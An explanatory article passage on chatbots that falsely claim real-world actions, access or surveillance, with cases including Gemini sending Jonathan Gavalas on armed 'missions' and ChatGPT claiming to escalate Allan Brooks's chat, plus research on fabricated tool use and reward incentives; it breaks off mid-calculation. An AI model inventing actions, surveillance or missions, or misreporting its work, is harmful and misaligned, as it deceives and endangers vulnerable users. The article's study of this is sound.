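# Chatbots that claim to act in the real world: invented surveillance, federal involvement and secret missions

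## What these claims are, and what a chatbot can really do or report

A chatbot is a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. These programs sometimes tell users that something has happened outside the conversation, for example, that a safety team has received an alert, that a search of a government database has turned up a name, or that agents are sitting in a car across the road. Often these statements are false. Some users have believed them and acted on them, and some of these cases have ended in death.

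A real-world claim is a statement that a chatbot presents as fact about its own actions or access, hidden actors, or events around the user. A spy story written at the user's request is fiction, so it doesn't count. It becomes a problem when the story continues and the reader can no longer tell it from a factual report.

This invented example combines several kinds of claim. A woman has been writing to a chatbot for some weeks about a grey van that parks on her street. One evening she types that the van is back. The chatbot replies, "I ran the plate. The van belongs to a federal contractor, and they have been watching your house since March. I've just sent a report to the safety team. Be at the car park behind the library at nine and photograph whatever is in the last row."

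"I ran the plate" is an access claim, a claim that the chatbot can see or has obtained outside information. For it to be true, the system would need a connection to a vehicle register, permission to search it, and the plate number, which the woman never typed. The line about the contractor is a surveillance claim, a claim that a government, company or person is watching or investigating the user. A contractor would have to be watching the house, and the chatbot would need some way of knowing that. Even if the van happened to be what the chatbot called it, the chatbot would still be guessing.

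"I've just sent a report" is an action claim, a claim that the chatbot has done or is doing something outside the conversation. It is true only if the program has a way to send messages, a message went out, and there is a safety team at the other end. The errand to the car park is a mission, a task in the physical world that a chatbot gives the user as part of an invented operation. An instruction is neither true nor false, but the story behind it is true only if somebody is running an operation and has a way of passing orders to the chatbot.

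ChatGPT has made a claim like the one about the safety team. When Allan Brooks, a Canadian user, tried to report his conversation, ChatGPT wrote that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", according to Wilkins in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the logs, concluded that ChatGPT could not do this.

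### How a chatbot produces a reply

Behind every chatbot of this kind is a language model: a very large mathematical function, fitted to an enormous body of text, that takes in text and gives out probabilities. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes how probable it is that this token comes next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. The loop continues until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. In symbols, the probability of a whole reply made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, given the text c that came before it, is

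P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A chatbot's language model calculates the probability of each word from the text before it. The chatbot writes "I've just sent a report" when those words are a probable continuation of the conversation, and writing them does not send a report.

The context, c, is all the text the model receives when it writes its next reply. The user's latest message is often a small part of it. The context normally also includes the earlier turns of the conversation, including the chatbot's own replies. If the chatbot links a van to a contractor in one reply, it draws on that claim when it produces the next. A delusional spiral occurs when the user and chatbot strengthen a false belief in this way, turn by turn, over a long exchange. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its replies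 less accurate, makes such a spiral more likely.

A chatbot usually receives a system prompt before the user's messages. This is a set of instructions from the company or developer, and most users never see it. It may set a tone, forbid certain subjects and include facts about the user. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, promised in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that ChatGPT would point people to local helplines when their location is known. A chatbot that names the user's town may therefore have got it from the app.

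Stored memory can be just as startling. A chatbot can seem to remember earlier conversations because the software around the model saves notes or passages from them and adds these to the context of later ones. The model itself does not change while someone talks to it, and it retains nothing from earlier chats. If a user mentions her sister's illness in April and forgets doing so, the chatbot may bring it up in June, and she could take that as proof that it has access to her sister's medical file.

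A persona is the character a model speaks as. The developer may set it (a patient tutor, for example), the user may ask for it, or the conversation may drift into it. A persona changes only which words the model is likely to produce. If a user asks the model to speak as an intelligence officer with clearance, it will write the sort of sentences such an officer might write, but it will have no more access to secret files than it had before.

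A model connected only to a chat window produces text, which the software shows on a screen. It cannot send an email or watch a street. It can change something outside the conversation only through its reader, for example if it tells a user to drive to the car park behind the library and she goes.

### When the model has tools

Many chatbots can now use tools as well as write text. A tool call is a request by the model, such as to search the web or send an email, that software carries out. The developer describes the available tools in the context, giving each tool's name, what it does and the inputs it needs. When a tool call is a probable continuation of the text, the model writes the tool's name and inputs in an agreed format. Software outside the model recognises the format, runs the search or sends the message (some products ask the user's permission first) and puts the result into the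 context, where it can inform what the model writes next.

Two kinds of text from a chatbot can look like an action. One is a tool call, which can make something happen. The other is an ordinary sentence such as "I've emailed them", which the model can produce whether a call succeeded, failed or was never made. The software can keep a tool log, its own record of which calls ran and what they returned, and anyone who has the log can check a claimed action against it.

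An AI agent is a model that makes many tool calls in a row to pursue a goal, with little or no human input between them. Agents can do real damage. According to a summary by Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy site critical of OpenAI, around 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and copied several of its private code repositories. Someone who had read about that attack could reasonably wonder whether a chatbot that claimed to have entered a government system had really done so.

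The July attack shows that models with suitable tools can reach places their makers did not intend. It does not support a claim made by a chatbot that has no tools, or only web search. Ordinary users may struggle to judge these claims because abilities vary between products and change from one version to the next. Even Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found ChatGPT so insistent about having reported itself that he briefly wondered whether the company had added the feature since he left.

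### Software, staff and police

A version of the surveillance claims is true. Companies do monitor conversations, using systems that run alongside the model and that the model usually neither controls nor sees.

The fullest public description of such a system is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026). Software analyses what users write and how they behave, using reasoning models and classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. (Language models that label or score another model's messages are called judge models, and researchers use them too.) When the software flags an account or a conversation, trained staff review the flagged part, its context and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case up for a deeper investigation. If the company finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it notifies the police.

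ChatGPT's replies play no part in that chain. According to Adler's account of the Brooks logs, the model cannot trigger a human review and has no access to the system that flags conversations. A chatbot may write "I have flagged this conversation" when OpenAI's software has in fact flagged it. The claim is still false, because the chatbot did nothing, but someone may read the conversation even if the user dismisses the claim as an invention.

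OpenAI's published rule for going to the police changed between August 2025 and April 2026. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), posted on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that a small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others, and "may refer" a case to law enforcement if it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It did not refer cases of self-harm, citing privacy. The April 2026 statement also mentions police only where the danger is to other people. A chatbot's claim that help is on its way is therefore especially dangerous for a suicidal user, who has no reason in OpenAI's published policy to believe it and should call the emergency services or a crisis line directly.

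A case in Canada tested the rule. In June 2025 OpenAI's misuse-scanning systems flagged the account of a person who, police allege, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company banned the account at the time and told nobody, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary told the Canadian minister that reviewers had not found credible and imminent planning. She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would now refer the same account. She also disclosed that the person had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the person's name became public. British Columbia has sued the company for failing to warn the police.

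On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no breakdown by country or agency, no count of arrests and no earlier quarter for comparison. Judging how well such a system works requires its precision, the share of flagged items that it flagged correctly, and its recall, the share of true cases that it catches. Neither can be calculated from a count of referrals. Tumbler Ridge was a failure of recall at the referral stage, because the software flagged the case but OpenAI did not refer it. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to particular statistics.

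OpenAI's reports to police may leave out what the chatbot said. In one of the two cases that OpenAI cited in support of its referrals, a farmer in Brazil spent 54 days in custody after the company passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. He is accused of having discussed plans to kill his young son, and denies guilt through his lawyer. According to Rijo, the lawyer objects that investigators received only what the man typed and none of ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right, investigators in such a case could not tell whether the chatbot had supplied part of the story.

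Anthropic has reported users as well. Markus Brinsa, a commentator on chatbot failures, reconstructs two cases from press reports in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026). On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at nine the following Tuesday. The man later told a reporter that he had been joking, and as of early September police had not arrested him. Six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. Automated monitoring flagged her messages, staff read them, and the company went to the police. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

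She faces a felony charge. The statute bears on whether a chat is private because it covers threats that someone sends or posts in a manner in which another person may view them. A conversation with a chatbot may qualify, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. A Florida man whom OpenAI had reported to the FBI pleaded guilty in August 2026 to charges under the same statute.

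Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, gives the company broad permission to disclose information when it believes in good faith that doing so is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Brinsa complains that Anthropic publishes what it may do but not who decides, how fast or against what threshold, though he does not object to the two reports themselves. Users therefore cannot tell from the published rules whether a given conversation is likely to reach the police. The days that passed in the San Francisco case suggest that a real referral need not be as immediate as the alerts chatbots invent.

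### Courts, parents and contractors

Police can also ask the company for user data. In its law enforcement policy, OpenAI (2025) commits to disclosing user data only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that there is a danger of death or serious injury and that the data is necessary to prevent it. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for content (what users and the chatbot wrote) and disclosed data in 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. It also received 224 requests for other account data and ten emergency requests, and disclosed data for one of the emergency requests.

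The number of requests is rising. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. These figures are small for a company with hundreds of millions of users, and in the second half of 2025 OpenAI disclosed the content of fewer than one account in a million. That is some comfort to the woman with the van, but it doesn't prove that nobody requested her data, and she might never hear of a request. Anthropic states in its fourth report on government requests that it notifies affected users unless it believes the law forbids it or there is an emergency, such as an imminent risk of serious harm. A user who hears nothing therefore can't tell whether nobody asked for her data or a secret order kept the company from telling her.

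Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. OpenAI sent 126,597 of them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2026, though several reports may concern the same user or file. According to OpenAI's child-safety report for early 2025, the center reviews reports and passes them to law enforcement.

Some real interventions are visible to the user, and they arrive outside the chatbot's ordinary replies. When ChatGPT identifies a request for abuse material, it stops the conversation with a warning, and if OpenAI suspends the account, the company emails the user the reason and the length of the suspension, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. OpenAI may also contact parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, by email, text message or push notification,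 if software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. It also notifies them when the teenager breaks the rules on violent threats, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. If a chatbot writes "your parents have been told", that could therefore be true, though OpenAI's reviewers and software, not the chatbot, would have notified them.

People also read chats for reasons unrelated to danger, so a stranger may have read a message without anyone suspecting its author of anything. Business Today reports in *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* that contractors who judge the accuracy of output from Microsoft Copilot's image editor can see users' prompts and uploaded photographs.

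Chatbot companies are under pressure to report more threats. The legal article *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues for a law requiring providers to report clear threats, with an independent body of experts deciding borderline cases. In December 2026, a group of 21 American prosecutors asked OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies in a letter to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to police or mental health crisis teams. The prosecutors complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police, WSOC-TV reports in *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*. OpenAI said in April that it notifies police of imminent and credible risks, but this is the company's own practice, which it can change.

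### Checking a claim

Whether a chatbot can send a report depends on which tools the product has at the time, and somebody often can read the conversation, whatever the chatbot has written about that. So it isn't safe for a relative to calm the woman with the van with a blanket answer like "a chatbot can't do that" or "nobody can read this". If she is told that nobody can read her chats and later learns from the news that staff read flagged ones, she may conclude that the chatbot was also right about the contractor.

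A more useful check is to look outside the chatbot's replies for the record that a claim would have left if it were true.

| Kind of claim | What would make it true | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Action claim: "I've sent a report" | A tool that can send it, a tool call that ran without error, and a recipient | The tool log, if the product shows one; the sent folder of any linked account; the supposed recipient, through contact details from another source |
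| Access claim: "I ran the plate" | A tool connected to the information and a result that came back | The tool log; any web page the chatbot cites, opened by hand; for personal details, saved memories, account settings and the user's own earlier messages |
| Surveillance claim about outsiders: "They are watching your house" | Somebody is watching, and the chatbot has a source for it | The source, if the chatbot can name one that exists; a trusted person who can come and look; a lawyer or the police |
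| Surveillance claim about the chat: "Staff are reading this" | A flag, a quality check or a legal demand, and a person who opens the conversation | The company's privacy and law-enforcement policies for what is possible; warnings in the app and emails from the company for what has happened, though their absence proves little |
| Assurance: "Nobody can read this" | No scanning, no staff access and no copy that a court could demand | The same policies, which at OpenAI and Anthropic contradict it |
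| Mission: "Be at the car park at nine" | A real person or organisation behind the operation, with a channel to the chatbot | The organisation itself, through a number or address found independently; another person, before setting out |

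## Documented cases: what the chatbots said and what the users did

Two cases show from start to finish what can happen when someone acts on a chatbot's claims. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man in Florida, set out on missions that Google's Gemini gave him and then died by suicide. Allan Brooks, the Canadian who tried to report his conversation with ChatGPT, spent part of three weeks warning people about a nonexistent discovery, until a second chatbot told him it wasn't real. Several times in both cases, the chatbot made a claim, the user acted on it, the expected result never came, and the chatbot explained the failure with another claim.

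### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Most of the public evidence comes from a lawsuit over Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Gavalas v. Google*. Joel Gavalas, the user's father, filed the 42-page complaint in a California federal court on 4 March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*. The complaint is one side's account, and the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* points out that it quotes messages without giving the full transcripts or their context. Jargon (2026), a Wall Street Journal columnist, had more evidence for *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*. The Journal reviewed chat transcripts, and she interviewed the father, who had found logs amounting to 2,000 printed pages on his son's computer.

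Gavalas ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief company. In 2025 he was separated from his wife and facing a domestic violence charge, to which he pleaded not guilty. His father knew of no mental illness. He began using Gemini in August for shopping, writing and travel plans. On 12 August he tried its voice feature, which responds to emotion in the speaker's voice, and told Gemini it was "way too real". Within days he was paying $250 a month for the top version. He named the chatbot Xia, and it came to call him its husband and its king.

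Gemini did not ask Gavalas to do anything when it first made claims about the real world. It allegedly began to speak as though it were influencing events, for instance by deflecting asteroids from the Earth, and took on a persona he had not asked for, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). Also in August, he asked whether they were role-playing. Gemini allegedly said no and called his question a "classic dissociation response", according to Chow's *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (2026).

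That answer probably matters more than the asteroids. Gavalas plainly told the chatbot about his doubt weeks before the first mission, and it answered falsely and suggested that the doubt was a symptom.

In September, Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset with whom he should cut contact. Father and son worked together every day, so Joel Gavalas was well placed to notice that something was wrong. Late that month, Jonathan suddenly quit his job. "He went dark on me," his father told Jargon. The claim about his father could isolate Jonathan from the person most likely to contradict the chatbot, though nobody has shown that it was why he quit and went dark.

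Gemini also allegedly urged him to buy weapons "off the books" and offered to find him an arms broker. He had agreed that same month to stay away from weapons as part of a deal with prosecutors.

For the first mission, Gemini told Gavalas that a humanoid robot, meant to be Xia's body, would land at Miami International Airport on a secret flight from the United Kingdom and travel on by truck. He was to wait at a storage site in Doral, near the airport, intercept the truck, stage a "catastrophic accident" and leave no witnesses. On 29 September he drove about 90 minutes to the site, armed. Gemini kept the story going when he arrived, telling him, "The operational window is clear." The robot and the truck did not exist, though the site and the companies Gemini had named were real.

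Gavalas told Gemini that the truck wasn't there. According to Beck, a reporter who covers court filings for the newsletter Court Watch, the chatbot replied that the Department of Homeland Security had detected him and was tracking his movements. It then wrote, "The mission is compromised. I am calling an abort. ABORT. ABORT. ABORT." The reply made the missing truck, which should have cast doubt on the whole story, seem like evidence of a real enemy who was close by and able to cancel the delivery.

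Nobody was hurt that day, but this was luck, because an armed man was waiting for a lorry and an ordinary one could have arrived while he was there.

Two claims of access seem to date from the same few days. Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that it had broken into a file server at the department's Miami field office, and that the server held information about an active investigation into him. When he sent it a photo of an SUV's licence plate, it answered, "Plate received. Running it now". It then told him that the plate belonged to a black Ford Expedition "from the Miami operation", and that "they" had followed him home. The Miami Herald's article mentions the plate exchange before it mentions the first drive, but the reference to the Miami operation suggests that the exchange came after the drive.

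Gemini can read the characters on a license plate in a photo, so "plate received" may well have been accurate. But there is no evidence that it looked the plate up. None of the press accounts of the case mentions a connection between Gemini and a vehicle register, or any sign that it had entered a government server.

Gemini allegedly also gave him a mission against Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which it called a "psychological strike", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit alleges Google chatbot was behind a user's delusions and death*. Then, on 1 October, it sent him back to the same storage site in Doral, saying its body was now a medical mannequin in a room there, and gave him a code for the door. When the code didn't work, Gemini again told him that something had compromised the mission and that he should withdraw, Jargon reports.

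A door code is an unusually clear test of a chatbot's claim because it either opens the door or doesn't. Gavalas tried the code, and it didn't work. The chatbot then gave him much the same explanation it had given for the truck two days earlier.

On the morning of 2 October he wrote that he could hear noises outside and that cars were driving slowly past, and asked whether "they" were watching him. Gemini told him to barricade the door, according to Beck. By then the chatbot was describing death as a way for him to join it, and when he wrote that he was terrified, it allegedly encouraged him to go on. It also directed him to a suicide hotline a couple of times during that conversation, which was their last before he died that day.

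### Google's reply and the state of the case

In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google expresses sympathy, concedes that "AI models are not perfect" and says that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. Spokespeople also told the Miami Herald and Time magazine that the conversations were fantasy role-play, an argument the published statement does not include.

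The transcripts partly support Google. Jargon reports that Gemini several times reminded Gavalas that it was a language model engaged in fictional role-play, and at other times tried to end the conversation. The scenario then resumed. NDTV, summarising The Wall Street Journal's analysis of more than 4,700 messages, reports that the chatbot tried to intervene at least 12 times and that Gavalas repeatedly steered the conversation back into the fiction. When Gemini dropped the persona, he became distressed.

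NDTV also reports that Gemini named real companies and places because Gavalas asked for them. This claim needs some caution because it is second-hand and the article dates his death three days later than the other accounts do. If it is right, Gavalas helped produce the details that made the story convincing. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Jargon that the real addresses strengthened Gavalas's belief, and that a missing building could have alerted him that the story was false.

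Still, the role-play defence has a problem, because role-play is harmless only while both parties know it is role-play. Gavalas asked Gemini whether they were role-playing. According to the complaint, it said no; according to the transcripts, it told him the opposite on other occasions. Someone who has received both answers from the same chatbot cannot tell from the chat which to believe. Edelson scorns the hotline defence, saying that if Google thinks a hotline is enough after weeks of building a delusional world, he looks forward to the company telling a jury so.

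Google's software flagged what Gavalas wrote while Gemini was inventing federal surveillance. According to the complaint, the account received 38 "sensitive query" flags in five weeks, but Google did not restrict it and apparently nobody stepped in.

In May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case. The company argues that the family's claims are really about what the chatbot wrote, although the family presents them as claims about its design, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). Google contends that courts have consistently refused to apply product liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective goods, to ideas and words, partly because of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It also points to Gavalas's own part in events: when Gemini once tried to end a conversation for safety reasons, he replied that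 it had misinterpreted him.

The family's lawyers answered in June that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", and that free speech gives nobody the right to sell a dangerous product because it mimics human language, according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). The judge had not ruled when Beck wrote about the motion. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told the Miami Herald that no court rulings yet establish how a chatbot developer should design its product, warn its customers or react to a troubling conversation. A dismissal would therefore settle a question about liability, not whether Gemini wrote the messages.

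Google has since announced a redesigned "Help is available" feature for conversations that indicate a possible crisis, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. A hotline makes sense when a user writes about suicide, but it is less clear how one would have helped Gavalas in September, when he was asking about a parked SUV.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

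The main evidence in Brooks's case is the transcript. He shared it with Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times, who published their account in August 2025. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied it too. The transcript is better evidence than a complaint because the reporters could see what each side wrote and in what order.

Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025. He started with a question about the number pi, then offered some amateur thoughts about mathematics, which ChatGPT treated as the beginnings of a new theory. ChatGPT soon claimed to have used the theory, in a simulation, to break a standard form of the encryption that keeps payments and messages private.

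If that had been true, much of the world's online security would have been at risk, and ChatGPT urged Brooks to warn people. He wrote to security specialists and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, but hardly anyone answered. ChatGPT told him that they were silent because his findings were so serious, and that at least one national security agency was probably watching him.

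The truck's absence plainly contradicted what Gemini had told Gavalas. Brooks had much less evidence against what ChatGPT had told him. Agencies routinely ignore unsolicited emails about mathematics, which could explain their silence as well as anything more exciting could. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether any of it was real, and the chatbot reassured him.

Brooks stopped believing in the discovery because of a different chatbot, Gemini. He gave it a summary of the discovery, without the three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, and it put the chance that the discovery was real at close to zero. When he confronted ChatGPT with this, it resisted at first and then admitted that the story was false. A few months later, Gemini allegedly told Jonathan Gavalas that it was checking license plates for him, so the brand of chatbot can hardly explain why only Brooks got a sober answer.

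Brooks then tried to report what had happened. Adler found that ChatGPT repeatedly assured Brooks that it had flagged the conversation and that people at OpenAI would look at it. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not escalate the conversation. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team and received automated messages before he reached a person.

After admitting that it had invented a discovery, ChatGPT invented a complaints procedure in the same conversation. The procedure was in some ways more believable than the discovery, since a company might well build one, and it could have persuaded Brooks that he did not need to contact anyone himself.

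Brooks sued OpenAI in California in November 2025, in one of seven suits against the company that his lawyers announced together. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and told reporters that it was reviewing the filings. It also said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

### Soelberg, Small and Torres

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. He had posted extensive chat logs online, and reporters found dozens of hours of material showing his conversations with a ChatGPT persona he called "Bobby", according to the Online News Association. Since he chose what to post, the logs may not be typical of the whole exchange. Adams's heirs are suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. They allege that ChatGPT affirmed his belief that a printer in the home he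 shared with his mother was a surveillance device, and that she was monitoring him. They also allege that it intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. Fortune (2026) listed the suit among the active cases in March. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and promised to review the filings.

OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) draws on an interview with Micky Small, a 53-year-old who lives in southern California. Small said the chatbot told her that she was 42,000 years old and had lived several past lives. She found this absurd at first, but as the chatbot kept insisting, she began to think it could be true. ChatGPT then gave her a place and an exact time to meet her soulmate. She went, and nobody came. The chatbot set another meeting, and again nobody came. Like Gavalas's door code, each appointment set a moment when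 the chatbot's claim would prove true or false. Small lost time and hope, but her story did not end in violence, and the cases that reach a court are the worst ones.

Eugene Torres, a New York accountant, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 about the idea that reality is a computer simulation. Drawing on Torres's transcript and on interviews, Hill reported in The New York Times that June that the chatbot told him he was one of a few souls meant to wake others from a false world. It advised him to stop taking prescribed medication and to see less of his friends. When he eventually accused it of lying, it wrote that it had manipulated him and twelve other people. It then told him to expose it by alerting OpenAI and the press, which led him to contact Hill.

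The confession is better read as a continuation of the delusion than as its end. ChatGPT had no memory of other people's chats, so it had no basis for its claim about twelve earlier victims. Its instruction to go to the press was another mission, though unlike Gavalas's missions it was harmless and turned out to be useful. Torres had correctly concluded that the chatbot had misled him, but it supported that conclusion with new false claims.

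### Two false assurances, and an early boast

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old in Texas, died by suicide in July 2025. His parents are among those who sued OpenAI that November, and CNN reviewed the logs of his last conversation with ChatGPT. The chatbot wrote that it was letting a human trained to help take over, but no human did. When Shamblin asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT replied that it could not, and that the message appears automatically when a conversation gets heavy.

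Shamblin received a false assurance while he was still in danger, whereas Brooks received his after the danger had passed. ChatGPT corrected the assurance only because Shamblin asked about it, and a person in that position may have no energy to question an offer of help. When ChatGPT explained the assurance, it may have been describing a real automatic message, or it may have made up a cause for words it had generated itself. The exchange alone isn't enough to tell which.

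Chatbots made claims of this kind before any of these cases. In February 2023, soon after Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, James Vincent of The Verge reported that it had claimed to have watched Microsoft's developers through their laptop webcams. The evidence was a chat log, and the episode was taken as a joke. Bing's chatbot had no long-term memory and no voice, and nobody had spent weeks building a relationship with it. A chatbot can therefore claim to see people without memory or a long relationship with the user, though both may help someone believe the claim.

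### Who introduced the false idea

The companies and the families disagree most about where the stories came from. Wallman's *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide* quotes the complaint against Google, which opens with the allegation that Gemini convinced Gavalas it was a "fully-sentient" superintelligence. Yet Edelson, the family's lawyer, told the Miami Herald that Gavalas "was asking the chatbot if it was sentient" and became convinced that it was. Even by Edelson's account, the family's case starts with a question from the user. Both sides have an interest in where the story came from, because the family needs to show that the product was defective and Google is better off if the user wanted a story.

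In Gavalas's case, it is hard to tell whether he or Gemini started the romance. According to the complaint, Gemini adopted a persona he hadn't requested, but in NDTV's summary, he declared his feelings and the chatbot reciprocated. In the same summary, Gemini cast him as a spy. As far as anyone has reported, the truck, the mannequin and the door code also came from Gemini. Both contributed to the SUV episode. Gemini had allegedly told Gavalas that agents were watching, he chose which car to photograph, and Gemini supplied the match.

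Brooks supplied the mathematics, and ChatGPT added the claims that he had made a breakthrough, that it broke encryption and that an agency was watching. Torres raised a philosophical puzzle, and the chatbot told him he had a special part in it. Soelberg seems to have been suspicious already, and the heirs accuse ChatGPT of confirming his suspicions and making them worse. Small insists that she never asked for any of it: "I did not prompt role play". But she believed in past lives before she used the chatbot, so it may have picked up the theme from her without being asked. Her recollection is sincere, but only the full log could show what she typed.

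In most of these cases, the user supplied a theme or a worry, and the chatbot added details that made it possible to act on, such as an address, a time or a named enemy. The false assurances to Brooks and Shamblin are different, because neither man had a delusion about safety teams or human operators for the chatbot to agree with. Brooks wanted to report a problem and Shamblin was in distress, and ChatGPT told each of them that somebody was going to help.

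## Why a model reports actions it never took and access it does not have

Brooks and Shamblin received their false assurances late in long conversations, but a chatbot can also produce one in its first reply to an ordinary request, before any fantasy has built up. If someone types "remind me to pay the rent tomorrow morning" into a chatbot that has no tools, it might answer, "Done! I've set a reminder."

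### How a request turns into "done"

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to email a summary of their conversation to her landlord, and the product has no email tool. Her request makes "sent" a likely reply, because the model's training text is full of exchanges in which someone asks for a favour and a colleague, shop or help desk answers "sent", "booked" or "I've passed this on to the team". In most of those exchanges, the writer had done what they reported. But the text contains only the request and the report, so the model learns that such reports tend to follow such requests and learns much less about the act in between.

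A correct answer depends on what the model can do in the particular product, but the model has no reliable internal record of that. The same model may run in an app with email, an app with only web search, or a chat window with no tools. Usually nothing in the context indicates that a tool is missing. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, note that developers give models descriptions of their tools but almost never tell them whether they will run again after the reply ends.

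A model may well write "I've sent it to your landlord" to a tenant if that sentence is a likely continuation of the conversation. Adding an email tool doesn't change this, because the model can still write the sentence without calling the tool.

Tang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a later action, such as a reminder or a callback, and gave them to four fairly small open models (models that anyone can download) that had no access to tools. In 8.7% of replies, the model claimed to have done something it had not done. Another 37.2% contained a promise the system could not keep, such as a promise to send a reminder at nine when the program runs only when the user writes.

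An automated checker labelled the replies and tended to overcount failures, such as promises of reminders that would never arrive. Correcting for the false alarms that human annotators found lowers the combined rate from 45.9% to at least 31.5%.

Models sometimes claim actions they never took even when they have a suitable tool. When the researchers gave the models a tool for saving notes between conversations, the models claimed in 10.4% of replies that a preference "has been saved" although they had not called the tool. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, made no false action claims in 5,860 replies. This is encouraging, but GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge, so it graded its own replies.

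### When the surrounding software is at fault

Some invented results depend as much on the software that runs the model as on the model itself. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) covers 13 models and reports fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, depending on the model. In 469 of the commercial models' wrong runs, no tool call was executed. In 462 of these, the model had written a tool request and its final answer in the same response. The software gave priority to the final answer and closed the task before the tool could run, which left an answer stating the result the model had predicted.

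The model Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs with one piece of software and in 93.5% with an interface designed for tool calls. A model's rate of invented tool use in one product may therefore not hold in another.

Tools can also fail without their output showing it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on their instructions. Whether they did this depended almost entirely on whether the software marked the result as a failure. When it did, the agents reported the failure honestly.

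A model's report can also be false because software changed a correct tool call before it ran. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 commands from real sessions. A tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, altered 12.0% of the commands that carried code, special characters or long text. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error 80.7% of the time. An agent that then reports success is mistaken, but its report matches what its context showed. Judgments based on transcripts alone attributed 95.1% of the failures to the model, although the software had caused more than half.

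Lost or garbled tool calls don't excuse what ChatGPT told Brooks, because ChatGPT had no tool for escalating a conversation.

### What training rewards

After a model has learned from text, its developer usually trains it further with rewards. The model writes several replies to the same request, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This works well when the scorer can check the answer, but badly when the reply reports an act the scorer cannot see.

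Take the tenant's email again, with invented numbers. An honest "I can't send email from here" earns 0.2, because it is polite but doesn't get the job done. A "Sent!" that the grader believes earns 1, and a "Sent!" that the grader catches earns 0. If the grader catches a false report with probability q, its expected reward is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0 = 1 − q

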